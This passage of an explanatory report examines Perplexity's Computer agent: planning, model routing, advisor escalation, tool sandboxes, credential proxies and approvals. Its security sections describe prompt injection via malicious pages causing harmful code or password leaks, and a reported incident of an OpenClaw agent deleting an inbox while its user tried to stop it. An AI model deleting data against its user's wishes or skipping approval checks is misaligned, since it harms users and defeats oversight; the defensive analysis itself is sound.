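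Systems differ in how much they plan before they start. Some write a full plan and change it only when something goes wrong. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes an agent for Android phones whose planner runs at the start and again whenever a subgoal fails. The instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, similarly require the main agent to get a plan before it acts and allow it to depart from the plan only if the evidence contradicts it. Other systems follow the basic agent loop and choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, an approach called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting".

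*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) compares the two approaches at the software company SAP. In the graph-based system, a planner selects agents and writes a dependency graph. An executor starts each subtask once the results it needs are ready, then evaluates the answer and continues, retries or stops. If it stops, a replanner edits the graph or, when the job needs different agents, searches for them and writes a new graph. The step-by-step system runs a single model in a loop, although the model can call several agents at once.

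The test consisted of 208 simulated business scenarios. Some offered the system fewer than ten agents to choose from, and others offered 200. The score is the share of the expected answer that appears in the final response. With 200 agents, the results were:

| Type of scenario | Plan fixed as a graph | Step-by-step planning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: one to three agents needed | 36% | 54% |
| Parallel: independent subtasks | 52% | 52% |
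| Complex: dependent and independent subtasks | 73% | 82% |
| Failure: incomplete or ambiguous answers | 32% | 59% |

With fewer than ten agents, both systems scored between 74 and 98 percent. The graph-based system handled failures especially badly as the number of agents grew, with its score falling from 94 percent in the smallest group to 32 percent in the largest. Dhanyamraju and colleagues suggest that its errors multiplied because it returned to the same confusing list of 200 agents each time its plan failed.

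They also warn that the results don't show that graphs are worse in general. The two systems differ in how they find agents, carry out subtasks and recover from failure, and any of these could explain the gap. The small and large groups used different scenarios, so the number of agents may not have lowered the scores. The largest group had only 50 scenarios, and each score had a margin of error of 11 to 30 points either way, so the nine-point gap on complex scenarios could be due to chance. The scoring also ignores false or irrelevant additions to an answer, which may favor the step-by-step system, since the graph-based one called fewer unnecessary agents.

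Computer probably combines the two approaches. According to the teardown, Computer shows the user a checklist before it starts work, which suggests that it plans in advance. It also creates extra sub-agents when it meets a problem, so it seems to revise the plan along the way. Because it creates sub-agents from a handful of types, it doesn't have to search through 200 of them as the SAP systems did. But it may have a similar difficulty with tools, since it has more than 400 connectors by the teardown's count.

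An agent can't plan every task at the start when the work has no fixed end. *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users* (Sugue, 2026) describes a feature that Perplexity released in November as a research preview. The user gives an agent a continuing role, such as monitoring bug reports, and the agent plans the tasks, carries them out and returns the results for review. It can't list next month's bugs, so it has to plan at least some of its tasks as the reports arrive.

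## How does it decide which model gets a subtask?

According to Perplexity, the orchestrator decides. At launch, this was Claude Opus 4.6, which split the request into subtasks and gave each one to the model it judged most suitable. Users can also choose models for specific subtasks, according to the launch announcement quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Perplexity Launches Computer, A Multi-Model AI System*.

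VentureBeat describes this override as the user stepping into the orchestrator's role. Someone who dislikes one model's prose could give the final draft to Gemini and leave the other subtasks as assigned. Techzine mentions the token budget as another reason to intervene. A subtask that involves reading hundreds of pages uses many tokens, so the user may prefer a cheaper model for it.

Some third-party guides give a different account of the mechanism. Digital Applied's *Perplexity Computer*, published two days after the launch, describes a "meta-router" in front of all the models. The router classifies each request by type and complexity, takes into account how quickly the user needs an answer, and picks a model within milliseconds. In this version, the choice is made before any large model has read the request.

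Digital Applied cites no source for the meta-router. Its guide also says that the $20 Pro plan included all 19 models, but at the time only $200 Max subscribers could use Computer. Digital Applied may have confused Computer with Perplexity's search engine, which has a setting that picks a model automatically. Perplexity's account is better supported because it comes from people who know the system, and because Ajit Singh's teardown, based partly on Computer's tool calls, also describes the orchestrator starting the sub-agents.

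Computer could still use a simple rule for part of the choice. In the teardowns, each type of sub-agent has its own model, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro for research. Opus may therefore pick only the type, with a lookup table supplying the model. That would also explain how Opus can use models that came out after its own training.

### Weighing quality against cost and delay

Engineers often treat routing as a matter of scoring each model on each subtask and picking the highest score. One common form is:

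score = Q − w × (C + v × T)

Q is the expected quality, measured as the percentage chance that the model gets the subtask right. C is the cost in cents, T is the delay in minutes, and v is the value of a minute to the user, also in cents. The weight w is how many points of quality the user would give up to save one cent.

Perplexity has not said that Computer calculates such a score. The numbers below are illustrative. Model A is large and expensive, model B is mid-sized and writes well, and model C is small and fast.

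| Subtask | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a price | 98%, 20¢, 3 min | 97%, 10¢, 2 min | 95%, 2¢, 1 min |
| Debug a script | 90%, 100¢, 8 min | 70%, 40¢, 6 min | 40%, 8¢, 4 min |
| Write a summary | 80%, 60¢, 6 min | 88%, 30¢, 5 min | 60%, 5¢, 2 min |

Suppose a minute is worth 10 cents and w is 0.2. For debugging, model A scores 90 − 0.2 × (100 + 10 × 8) = 54. Model B scores 50 and model C about 30, so A gets the subtask. If w rises to 0.4, A drops to 18 and B wins with 30. The same calculation for all three subtasks gives:

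| Weight w | Price | Debugging | Summary | Total cost | Chance that all three are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | B | $1.50 | 78% |
| 0.2 | C | A | B | $1.32 | 75% |
| 0.4 | C | B | B | $0.72 | 59% |
| 1 | C | C | C | $0.15 | 23% |

Even when cost and delay have zero weight, the most expensive model doesn't get every subtask, because B is better at writing. As that weight increases, the price lookup is the first subtask to move to the small model, because the move lowers quality by only three points.

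The last column assumes that the three subtasks fail independently. Moving the debugging from A to B saves 60 cents but cuts the chance of a fully correct result by about 17 percentage points. A router that scores each subtask separately doesn't account for this drop, so it may choose a cheaper model for a step that the whole job depends on.

A good router would also count a subtask's delay only when it makes the whole job finish later. In the Japan example, the restaurant list could take three minutes longer without holding up the itinerary, because the reservations also had to wait for the route. Using a slower, cheaper model for the list would therefore not make the user wait longer.

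### Effort levels and hard limits

In September, Perplexity added an effort setting that works rather like the weight. According to Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, the user picks a level from Light to Ultra, and Perplexity selects the model and the amount of reasoning. Light suits jobs like sorting invoices into a spreadsheet, and Ultra suits decisions like whether to enter a new market. Under Custom, the user still chooses the model and the reasoning level.

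In October, Perplexity named OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the model that powers Light. This suggests that at least the main model is preset for the level rather than chosen anew for every job. Perplexity also lets eligible Pro and Max subscribers use GPT-6 Astra for Computer tasks and for "supporting agents", so Astra's use in Computer now extends beyond the company's own operations.

Business customers can set a default effort level for each role and limit which levels its members see. According to Releasebot, these settings don't override an explicit effort choice or a Custom configuration. An administrator therefore can't control spending through the default alone, though plan and organisation-wide limits still apply.

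Some rules exclude a model no matter how well it would score. Users can't select a model that their plan doesn't include. Privacy also limits the choice, because the hybrid mode for Macs keeps confidential steps on the user's machine.

That limit protects the user's privacy but can make answers worse, because hybrid mode gives the confidential parts of a job to a smaller model. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, told Nuñez that confidential work is often the most important to get right.

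### Rules, trained routers and language models

A router has to estimate Q because its true value is unknown until the model has done the work. The simplest method is a fixed rule for each type of task, such as sending all code to Claude. These rules are fast and easy to check, but they ignore differences within a type. *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture*, from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, gives the example of a user who urgently needs help with a security flaw in login code. A router based on subject sends this to a general coding model without accounting for the urgency or the security risk.

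A trained router learns from past results or preferences. Two early research systems showed the main variants. FrugalGPT tried a cheap model first and moved to a more expensive one if a scoring program rated the answer poorly. RouteLLM learned from people's preferences between answers and chose a strong or a weak model before either started.

Both methods choose a model for a whole task, which suits short questions better than long agent jobs. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Neither did better than sending tasks to the two models at random for the same total cost. In long jobs, difficulty often appears only after work has begun, when a test fails or a file is missing.

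Perplexity now has its own models for fast decisions, called Decider, which choose among given answers instead of writing text. A Decider model takes a text, such as a web page or the record of an agent's work, and one or more questions about it, each with a list of options. It calculates a probability for every option in one pass. Other software can then apply a threshold, for example by escalating a subtask if the chance that it is difficult exceeds 30 percent.

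The model can use all the questions when it processes the shared text, but it can't directly use one question when it processes another. This makes each answer depend less on what else the user asks. In *黄仁勋「每天都在用」的 Perplexity 开始重构 Attention，把「判断」做成了一个独立模型*, 郑 (2026) reports that version 1.3, released in November, averaged 91.6 percent accuracy on 63 classification tasks, 6.54 points higher than the classifier Perplexity used before.

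These decisions cost very little. *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a million input tokens cost one cent on one model and two cents on the other, and lists routing among the models' intended uses. At the higher price, a decision based on 5,000 tokens costs a hundredth of a cent.

Decider makes a fast router like the one in Digital Applied's guide technically plausible, but it is not evidence that Computer has one. A company can sell a model that can route without using it to route, and the production use 郑 describes is a security review, in which Decider processed 7,000 agent sessions in a day and prompted 14 rule changes.

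In a small experiment described in *Routing with Jev, Laya and LangChain4j Agentic, part 2*, the IBM developer advocate Dubois (2026) replaced the language model that supervised a car-rental assistant with Jev, a fast decision model from another company. Jev immediately worked well for clear requests that needed one specialist, but ambiguous requests went badly because the router sent each one to a single sub-agent. Dubois had to change the router's questions and add a step that could send one request to several agents.

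A language model such as Opus can handle that kind of request more easily, because it can read the whole conversation and split the work before assigning it. Developers can also add a model by describing it in the instructions, without training a new router. But this method is slower and uses more tokens, and the choice depends on how accurate the descriptions are. If one model is described as the best writer, the orchestrator may keep choosing it long after a better one has come out.

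### Do the usage figures show specialisation?

Matching models to subjects is worthwhile only if different models are best at different subjects. Perplexity's main evidence for such differences is that business use shifted during 2025 from two models handling over 90 percent of the tasks to no model handling more than 25 percent.

Customers' choices also varied by field. In December 2025, they most often used Gemini Flash for visual output, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for software engineering and GPT-5.1 for medical research, according to *Perplexity's new Computer is another bet that users need many AI models* and Data Phoenix. Drawing on this pattern, Perplexity's executives told VentureBeat that a marketing team would generally get worse results from Claude than from Gemini, and that the reverse was true for an engineering team.

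The figures don't show that, partly because Perplexity's own routing helped cause the shift. If Perplexity's software sends coding tasks to Claude, Claude's share of coding will rise whether or not it is the best coder. Using that share to justify the routing would be circular.

New releases could also have spread out the usage. In 2025, a new frontier model came out every 17.5 days on average, or about 21 in the year. Even if all of them were equally good at everything, the old leaders would lose much of their share if each customer tried a new one from time to time. The figures also count each model separately, so when some customers move from one version of Claude to the next, Claude's usage is split between the two. A single company could supply half of all the work through three models without any of them passing 25 percent.

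Customers may pick a model for other reasons, such as Claude's reputation for code or Gemini Flash's speed. Perplexity also found that users often switch models to get the results they want. Some of them may be retrying after a bad answer, which can help even with the same model.

The preferences also went out of date quickly. By Computer's launch in February, Perplexity was using Opus 4.6 for coding and GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.1. This supports having a system that can switch models, but it also means Perplexity has to keep testing them.

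A direct test would give the same tasks to every model and have people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would then compare using the best single model for everything with using the best model for each field. In the illustrative table above, model A averages 85 percent on debugging and writing. Using A for debugging and B for writing raises the average to 89 percent, a four-point gain from specialisation. The usage figures don't include this comparison.

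### When the cheaper model is in charge

In Computer's launch design, a strong and expensive model plans the job and hands work to the others. Advisor escalation reverses this. A cheaper model runs the job and consults a stronger one when it needs help. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), published in April, sets out the procedure:

1. The cheaper model, or executor, works through the task in the usual agent loop.
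2. When it meets a decision it can't reasonably make, it calls the advisor as it would call a tool.
3. The advisor reads the context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.
4. The executor continues with that advice.

The advisor doesn't use tools or write anything for the user. Its advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long, which keeps the cost of its output low. Its input can cost more, because a prompt late in a long job may contain 100,000 tokens, and the advisor may have to read much of it.

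Anthropic tested its small model Haiku on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web. Haiku scored 19.7 percent alone and 41.2 percent with Opus as an advisor. With the advisor, Haiku scored 29 percent lower than the mid-sized model Sonnet did alone, but cost 85 percent less per task.

With an Opus advisor, Sonnet also scored 2.7 points higher on a coding test and cost 11.9 percent less per task. However, Sonnet used extended reasoning in this test only when it worked alone. Reasoning uses tokens, so turning it off may account for part of the saving. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, warns that results depend on the task and that the method is less suitable when every step needs the stronger model's full ability.

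### Perplexity's cheaper orchestrator

In July 2026, Perplexity previewed a retrained orchestrator, based on GLM 5.2, that could call a frontier model when needed. Perplexity claimed that the orchestrator performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 for about a third of the cost.

The base model was a reasonable choice for this. Its maker, Z.ai, trained it on long agent tasks and gave it a context window of one million tokens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. It cost $1.40 per million input tokens, or $0.26 for tokens already in the cache. At those prices, the earlier 100-step job, with its five million input tokens, would cost about $7 without caching and about $1.40 with it, plus output. Perplexity's costs may differ, since it can run an open-weight model itself.

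A post by Srinivas, summarised by TraeAI, puts the cost at 0.344 times that of Opus. The saving on a whole job depends on what that figure includes. If it covers only the orchestrator, and the orchestrator accounts for 40 percent of a job's cost, the total falls by about 26 percent because the sub-agents still cost the same.

Srinivas also said that the new model was already the second most used orchestrator on Computer, after Opus 4.8. Many users had therefore accepted it, though they may have chosen it for its price. That ranking puts GPT-5.5, which had become the default in May, third at best, so either Perplexity had changed the default or much of the use came from people who had picked another model.

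In August, Perplexity published more specific results for escalation, in connection with Portable Computer, which runs on the user's own hardware. The test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Alone, Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, completed 59.6 percent of the tasks. With Claude Opus 5 as an advisor, it completed 73.0 percent, at an estimated $0.415 per run. Opus 5 alone completed 82.4 percent, at $0.65.

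The advisor therefore closed 59 percent of the gap between the two models, for 64 percent of the cost of using Opus throughout. Assigning tasks at random might do as well. If Perplexity had sent a random 59 percent of the tasks to Opus and the rest to Qwen, the expected score would also be 73 percent, and the average cost would be about $0.38 plus the cost of running Qwen. Escalation is cheaper than this only if a run by Qwen alone costs more than about eight cents.

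Escalation also lets the smaller model keep most of the work on a private machine. Nuñez (2026), in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*, reports that every task starts on the device by default and that the system asks permission before using the cloud. The user can refuse, at the risk of a worse result.

### Knowing when to ask

An advisor helps only if the executor consults it at the right time. Sowietzki and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to consult the advisor, using a small Gemini model as the executor and a larger one as the advisor. The table gives the share of tasks each system solved and the cost of the test. The last column covers τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations.

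| System | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Orchestrator decides when to ask | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| Fixed rules for when to ask | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| Trained controller | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Large model alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

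When the orchestrator decided when to request advice, it made only about one request for every two tasks. Most requests came in the last third of the job, too late to prevent much of the damage from a bad plan. Models are poor at detecting their own mistakes, so the orchestrator may not request help when it has made one.

The fixed rules called the advisor near the beginning and end of a job and when progress stalled. The trained controller was a small separate program that looked at how far the job had got, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the executor had already received advice. It learned from the final results, with a penalty for each consultation:

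score = success − penalty × number of consultations

Success is 1 if the system solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. This is the earlier routing formula applied to a different choice, and the weight again has a large effect. On SWE-bench, a fivefold increase in the penalty cut consultations from 2.78 to 1.55 per task and the cost from $22.09 to $16.63, but the success rate also fell, from 48.0 to 29.3 percent.

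The timing of consultations mattered as well as their number. A system that requested advice at random points, 2.53 times per task, solved only 28 percent of the SWE-bench tasks. Even the trained controller failed on some of them, and in 58 percent of those failures the main problem was that the executor received relevant advice but didn't act on it.

The experiment used one pair of models and 40 or 50 test tasks per benchmark, so the exact figures may not carry over to Computer, but the results are still relevant to its GLM orchestrator. A cheap model that can call a frontier model won't necessarily do so often enough, and Perplexity's retraining would have to teach it when to call and to follow the answer it gets. The best time to call also varies with the work. On SWE-bench, the trained controller made more than half of its consultations just before delivery, while in customer service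 it made 82 percent of them in the middle of the job. A single rule for when to escalate is therefore unlikely to suit the many kinds of work Computer handles.

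## What tools do the sub-agents have, and where do they run?

Any model the orchestrator picks for a subtask needs tools to act on anything outside the conversation. In its launch announcement, Perplexity promised each task an isolated computing environment with a real file system, browser and tool integrations, according to Neowin's *Perplexity Computer unifies different AI capabilities into a single system*. The fullest public list of the tools is in the teardown *Perplexity Computer*, which relies largely on an earlier teardown by Ajit Singh.

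### The tools by function

| Function | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| Web search | Search the general web, social media, or collections of academic papers, people, images, videos and products |
| Page reading | Fetch the text of a page or take a screenshot of it |
| Browser | Click through a site, fill in forms, or visit many pages at once |
| Files | Create, read, edit and search files |
| Code | Run commands and programs, and install extra software |
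| Connectors | Read from or act in more than 400 outside services |
| Memory | Look up and store facts about the user |
| Scheduling | Start a job later or at regular times, or wait for an event |
| User approval | Ask permission for a risky action, or ask a question |

This list covers Computer as a whole. It's not known which tools each type of sub-agent receives. If Singh is right about the two-level limit, presumably only the orchestrator has the tool that starts sub-agents.

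The search tools use Perplexity's own index of more than 200 billion web addresses, and half of all searches finish within 358 milliseconds. The browser tool is slower, but it can handle pages that need clicks, such as a restaurant's booking form. VentureBeat reports that Perplexity built the browser tool on technology from Comet, its web browser. According to the teardown, the browser tool appears to run separately from the code sandbox, with a different network address, so that a malicious web page can't directly reach a task's files.

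Connectors use OAuth, a standard way to grant one service limited access to another. A user who connects Gmail signs in with Google, and Google issues a token that Computer can use in place of the password. Computer also has connectors for Slack, GitHub, Notion, Salesforce and Snowflake. Users can add their own connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools.

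Memory carries a user's preferences from one conversation to the next, so a shellfish allergy mentioned in March could still affect a restaurant booking in May. Users can view and delete these memories, and Computer doesn't use them in incognito mode.

### From a sales database to a chart

Suppose a manager wants a chart of last year's monthly sales in four regions, and the company keeps its records in Snowflake, a cloud database for business data. Perplexity has not published a full record of such a job, so the steps below are based on features that outsiders have described and on ordinary engineering practice.

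1. The sub-agent makes a tool call to the Snowflake connector. The connector has built a semantic layer, a guide to what the tables and columns mean, partly from the history of queries that staff have run before.
2. With that guide, Computer turns the request into SQL, the standard language for database queries: `SELECT region, month, SUM(net_amount) FROM orders WHERE year = 2025 GROUP BY region, month`.
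3. Software outside the sandbox adds the credentials for the company's Snowflake account. Snowflake checks what that account may read and returns 48 rows, one for each region and month.
4. The sub-agent saves the rows in the sandbox as `sales.csv`.
5. It writes a short Python script that reads the file and draws the chart, then runs the script from the command line.
6. The script saves `sales.png`. If two labels overlap, the sub-agent edits the script and runs it again.
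7. The sub-agent tells the orchestrator where to find the chart, since sub-agents hand over their work as files.

NeuronFeed, a technology news site, confirms the middle of this sequence for the enterprise version, in which Computer writes queries, runs them and returns structured results. The second step is probably the riskiest, because a word like "sales" could mean orders placed or payments received, with or without refunds. Past queries help because they show how the company usually counts, but they also pass on any mistake that staff have been repeating. The sandbox can't catch such a mistake, because the code still runs without errors when it plots the wrong number.

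### What a microVM isolates

Models sometimes write faulty code, and misleading text in a web page or document can cause them to write harmful code. A service with many customers therefore has to isolate each task's code from other customers' code.

A container is the lighter way to isolate a program. It gives the program its own files and its own view of the system, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, disks and network connections. If code in one container exploits a flaw in that kernel, it may reach the other containers.

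A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, and the processor enforces the boundary around it. Code that takes over this kernel still controls only one virtual machine. To get out, it would also have to exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines. Ordinary virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory. A microVM leaves out most of the simulated devices to avoid both problems.

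Amazon's open-source Firecracker software starts a microVM in as little as 5 milliseconds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026). The teardown gives a limit of 125 milliseconds. Both times are much shorter than the seconds a model may spend writing a tool call.

### Three descriptions of the sandbox

Perplexity has described Computer's sandbox at three points in 2026, in growing detail:

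| | Launch, February | Sandbox API, March | SPACE, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | An "isolated compute environment" | A Kubernetes pod for each session | A Firecracker microVM for each task |
| Saved state | A real file system | Files persist, and work can resume hours later | Files and live memory, kept for up to a week |
| Passwords | Not described in launch reports | An outside proxy adds them | They stay outside the sandbox |

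The Sandbox API lets other developers run code in the kind of environment that Computer uses. According to NeuronFeed, it grew out of Perplexity's internal systems and supports Python, JavaScript and SQL. The consultancy Gend's article *Perplexity Sandbox API* describes the code as running in containers.

The teardown gives a different account, citing Perplexity's post about the Sandbox API for the claim that each session ran in a Firecracker microVM with two virtual processors, 8 GB of memory and about 20 GB of disk. Both accounts can be true, because Kubernetes can run a pod inside a microVM. Perplexity also had experience with Firecracker. According to Tizkova's *How Perplexity implemented advanced data analysis for Pro users in 1 week*, Perplexity adopted sandboxes from the company E2B, which use Firecracker, to run code for its search engine in 2024. Still, none of this establishes which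 technology Computer used on launch day.

*What Is Perplexity SPACE?* (Karo, 2026) reports Perplexity's claim that every Computer session now runs on SPACE, short for Sandboxed Platform for Agentic Code Execution. Perplexity had been using SPACE internally for two months when it announced the platform on 15 July, which puts its first use in about mid-May. Computer launched in February, well before that, so we can't assume the launch version had SPACE's features.

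#### How work survives a pause

In the Sandbox API, a program intercepts each request to read or write a file and passes it to persistent storage. If the manager's job pauses after step 4, `sales.csv` is still there when the job resumes. NeuronFeed reports that a session resumes with its "full state intact", but doesn't specify whether that includes programs that were running when it paused.

SPACE saves running programs by taking snapshots of the files and live memory, as often as once a minute. If a script has processed 40,000 of 100,000 rows when the session pauses, it can continue from row 40,001. After a crash, the most recent snapshot might be about a minute old.

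SPACE can also branch a session into several sandboxes, so a sub-agent could clean a large table once and then try a different analysis in each copy. However, a snapshot restores only what is inside the sandbox. Restoring it doesn't unsend an email sent after the snapshot, and the restored agent could send that email again unless another record shows that it was already sent.

In the week before the announcement, SPACE created more than 1.25 million sandboxes, or about 124 a minute. It also handled 11.9 million reconnections to existing sandboxes, between nine and ten for each new one, which suggests that pausing and returning is routine. NeuronFeed reported in March that Computer ran "thousands of sessions per minute", but that figure probably included sessions in progress or reconnections as well as new sessions.

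#### How passwords stay outside

Code in the Sandbox API has no direct network access. Its requests to other services pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. In the Snowflake example, the sub-agent's code sends a request without a password. The proxy checks the destination, adds the matching credentials and forwards the request. Cloudflare, which sells a similar product, publishes an example in which a proxy adds a secret token to any request to GitHub.

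This defeats a common attack in which a malicious document causes the model to print every password it can find, because the sandbox contains none. But the code can still use the account through the proxy. A request to delete a sales table would get the same credentials as a request to read it, so the deletion could succeed unless the proxy or Snowflake forbids it. The company can reduce this risk by connecting Computer through a read-only Snowflake account.

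SPACE also lets customers encrypt their saved data with their own keys. Once a customer revokes the key, a new sandbox can't read the data, but revoking it can't recall data that an agent has already emailed or uploaded. SiliconANGLE therefore goes too far when it cites the sandbox restriction to call the arrangement "completely secure".

*Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Perplexity released SPACE as open-source software in October. Outside engineers can now examine its design, which makes SPACE the best documented of the three sandboxes, but they have to trust Perplexity's claim that its own servers run the same code.

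### Search as Code

An ordinary search agent writes a query, reads the results and writes the next query. All the results go into its prompt, including the useless ones. The Perplexity engineer Nikolenko (2026) says in *Search as Code*, a summary of a conference talk, that making tool calls one at a time like this floods the context window.

In June, Perplexity introduced an alternative called Search as Code, first in Computer and in its Agent API for developers. The model writes a Python program that runs many searches, and only the results that the program selects go into the prompt. The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines* describes three layers:

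- **The model** works out a search strategy and writes the program.
- **The sandbox** runs the program and stores intermediate results.
- **The Agentic Search SDK**, a library of ready-made functions, lets the program use separate parts of Perplexity's search engine to find pages, filter them, remove duplicates and rank the rest.

In a hypothetical task where 200 searches each return 2,000 tokens, the model has to read 400,000 tokens of results. A program that keeps one 50-token line from each search would reduce that to 10,000.

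#### Perplexity's results

Perplexity tested the method on 200 serious software vulnerabilities published between 2023 and 2025. For each one, the agent had to find the software maker's official notice, the affected product and the version that fixed the flaw. News articles didn't count. The model wrote a program with three stages:

1. It ran searches in parallel, with queries adapted to the way each maker formats its notices.
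2. It looked for gaps in the results and ran further searches to fill them.
3. It checked that the vulnerability, product and fixed version matched.

Perplexity reports 100 percent accuracy with 85.1 percent fewer tokens than its standard method, while competing systems got less than a quarter of the data right. This task suits the method unusually well because it repeats one search 200 times and the answers have a predictable form.

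On broader tests, Search as Code outscored Perplexity's earlier system by smaller margins of 19.8 points on DSQA, 12 on WANDR and 5.5 on BrowseComp. It beat products from OpenAI, Anthropic and two search companies on four of five tests and roughly tied with OpenAI on the fifth.

Perplexity ran these comparisons itself and created WANDR, the test where it led competitors by the most. It has since released WANDR's 500 tasks, so others can repeat that part. According to MarkTechPost's *Perplexity AI Releases WANDR*, Search as Code leads with 0.363 on the more lenient score and 0.133 on the stricter one, out of a possible 1. Even the leading system misses most of what these broad research tasks ask for.

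#### Outside tests

*OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source version of the idea and tests it with OpenAI's Codex. One group of runs used Codex's built-in web search, and the other used programs that the model wrote with the new library. Both groups used the same OpenAI model and had a limit of 30 minutes per task.

| Test and measure | Built-in search | Search as Code |
|---|---|---|
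| BrowseComp: correct answers | 82.3% | 85.2% |
| BrowseComp: time per task | 473 seconds | 330 seconds |
| BrowseComp: model cost per task | 14.3¢ | 9.1¢ |
| WideSearch: score for table rows | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| WideSearch: time per task | 767 seconds | 540 seconds |
| WideSearch: model cost per task | 18.6¢ | 16.3¢ |

The time savings of about 30 percent are the clearest result. The difference in accuracy on BrowseComp could easily be luck. Search as Code correctly answered 14 questions that built-in search got wrong, and the reverse happened on nine. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 40 percent of the time. The cost figures leave out the search providers' charges.

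Token use fell by 37.8 percent on BrowseComp and 13.8 percent on WideSearch, far less than the 85.1 percent in Perplexity's vulnerability test. Liu and colleagues used different search services, a different model and different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 85 percent is close to a best case.

The two groups in the *OpenSaC* experiment used different search services and also differed in who controlled the steps. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) avoids that problem by giving every agent the same underlying search system. With five models, agents that processed search results through their own programs succeeded 4 and 7.56 percentage points more often on two tests than agents that could only change their queries. This is better evidence that the programs help, although the experiment did not test Perplexity's version.

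Search as Code also adds a new source of error. If a filter in the program discards the only page with the right answer, the model never sees it and may conclude that it doesn't exist. The program leaves a record of what it searched and discarded. WinBuzzer's *Perplexity Lets AI Agents Write Their Own Search Code* (2026) points out that someone has to review the code, because its selection rules affect whether users can trust the answer. Most Computer users are unlikely to review it themselves.

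### Is an agent in the cloud safer?

When Computer launched, Srinivas told Goldman that local agents such as OpenClaw were like malware, because their broad access makes it easy to damage data or expose secrets. Computer instead ran in a locked-down environment on Perplexity's servers, where a destructive command might ruin the task but wouldn't damage the user's laptop.

Central control also lets Perplexity monitor the system, add safeguards and update it for everyone at once, as PYMNTS's *Perplexity Challenges OpenClaw With Managed AI Agent* notes. OpenClaw users have to manage the machine and its permissions themselves.

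The timing helped Perplexity's case because, that same week, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, posted screenshots of attempts to stop OpenClaw from deleting an entire email inbox. According to VentureBeat, Yue described running to the Mac mini that hosted the agent "like I was diffusing a bomb".

But this incident is a poor argument for a cloud sandbox. Yue was about to lose email, which an agent can delete without running on the user's machine. Computer's Gmail connector works from Perplexity's servers, and if the user has given it permission to delete messages, the sandbox around the code won't protect them. The same applies to a customer list in Salesforce or a shared folder in Google Drive. NVIDIA similarly warns in its guidance on agent workspaces that measures against data theft don't prevent other harmful actions, such as destructive changes to data.

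The sandbox therefore protects the user's machine and protects customers from each other's code. The risk to connected accounts depends mainly on what each connector is allowed to do. Connecting more accounts makes Computer more useful but also increases the damage one bad decision can cause.

#### What approvals add

Approvals address this remaining risk. According to the teardown, Computer needs the user's explicit consent before it sends an email, posts a message, makes a purchase or deletes a file. If OpenClaw had needed consent for each batch of deletions, Yue could have stopped it from a phone.

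How much protection this gives depends on what triggers the request. If the harness blocks every deletion until the user agrees, the model can't skip the check. But if the request is sent only when the model calls a tool, the model may treat a deletion as routine tidying and go ahead without approval. The teardown lists approval as a tool the model calls but also describes it as a requirement, so it's unclear which design applies.

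The actions on the list all change something. Reading is not on it, so Computer could apparently read a whole sales database without asking. Leaving it out is reasonable for convenience, since a research job may involve hundreds of reads, but confidential data can then enter a prompt before the user has approved anything. Approvals also depend on the user's attention, and someone who gets forty requests in a day may start agreeing without reading them.

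### The move onto users' machines

Two weeks after launching Computer with a warning about local access, Perplexity announced a product that has it. It has since released three ways to combine Computer with a user's own hardware, and they differ mainly in where the models run:

| Version in 2026 | Where the models run | When data goes to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Computer, announced in March | Mainly in the cloud | Whenever a cloud model needs it |
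| Portable Computer, August | On the device by default | When the user approves a cloud step or sends work to an outside service |
| Hybrid Compute, September | In the cloud and on a Mac | For the parts of a task not treated as confidential |

#### Personal Computer

As first announced, Personal Computer ran around the clock on a Mac mini, and users could control it from any device. The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026) lists its safeguards: approval for sensitive actions, a full record of every session and a switch that stops the agent. Personal Computer was available through a waiting list until April, when Perplexity opened it to all Max subscribers, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026).

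The original safety argument applies only partly to this version, because the agent can now reach the user's own files and damage them by mistake. Protection comes from permissions and supervision instead of from keeping the agent away from those files. With the stop switch, Yue would not have had to run to the Mac mini, but the switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time. Voorhees (2026) explains in *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* that most of the model's work still took place in the cloud. A file could therefore be stored on the Mac while its contents went to a remote model.

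#### Portable Computer

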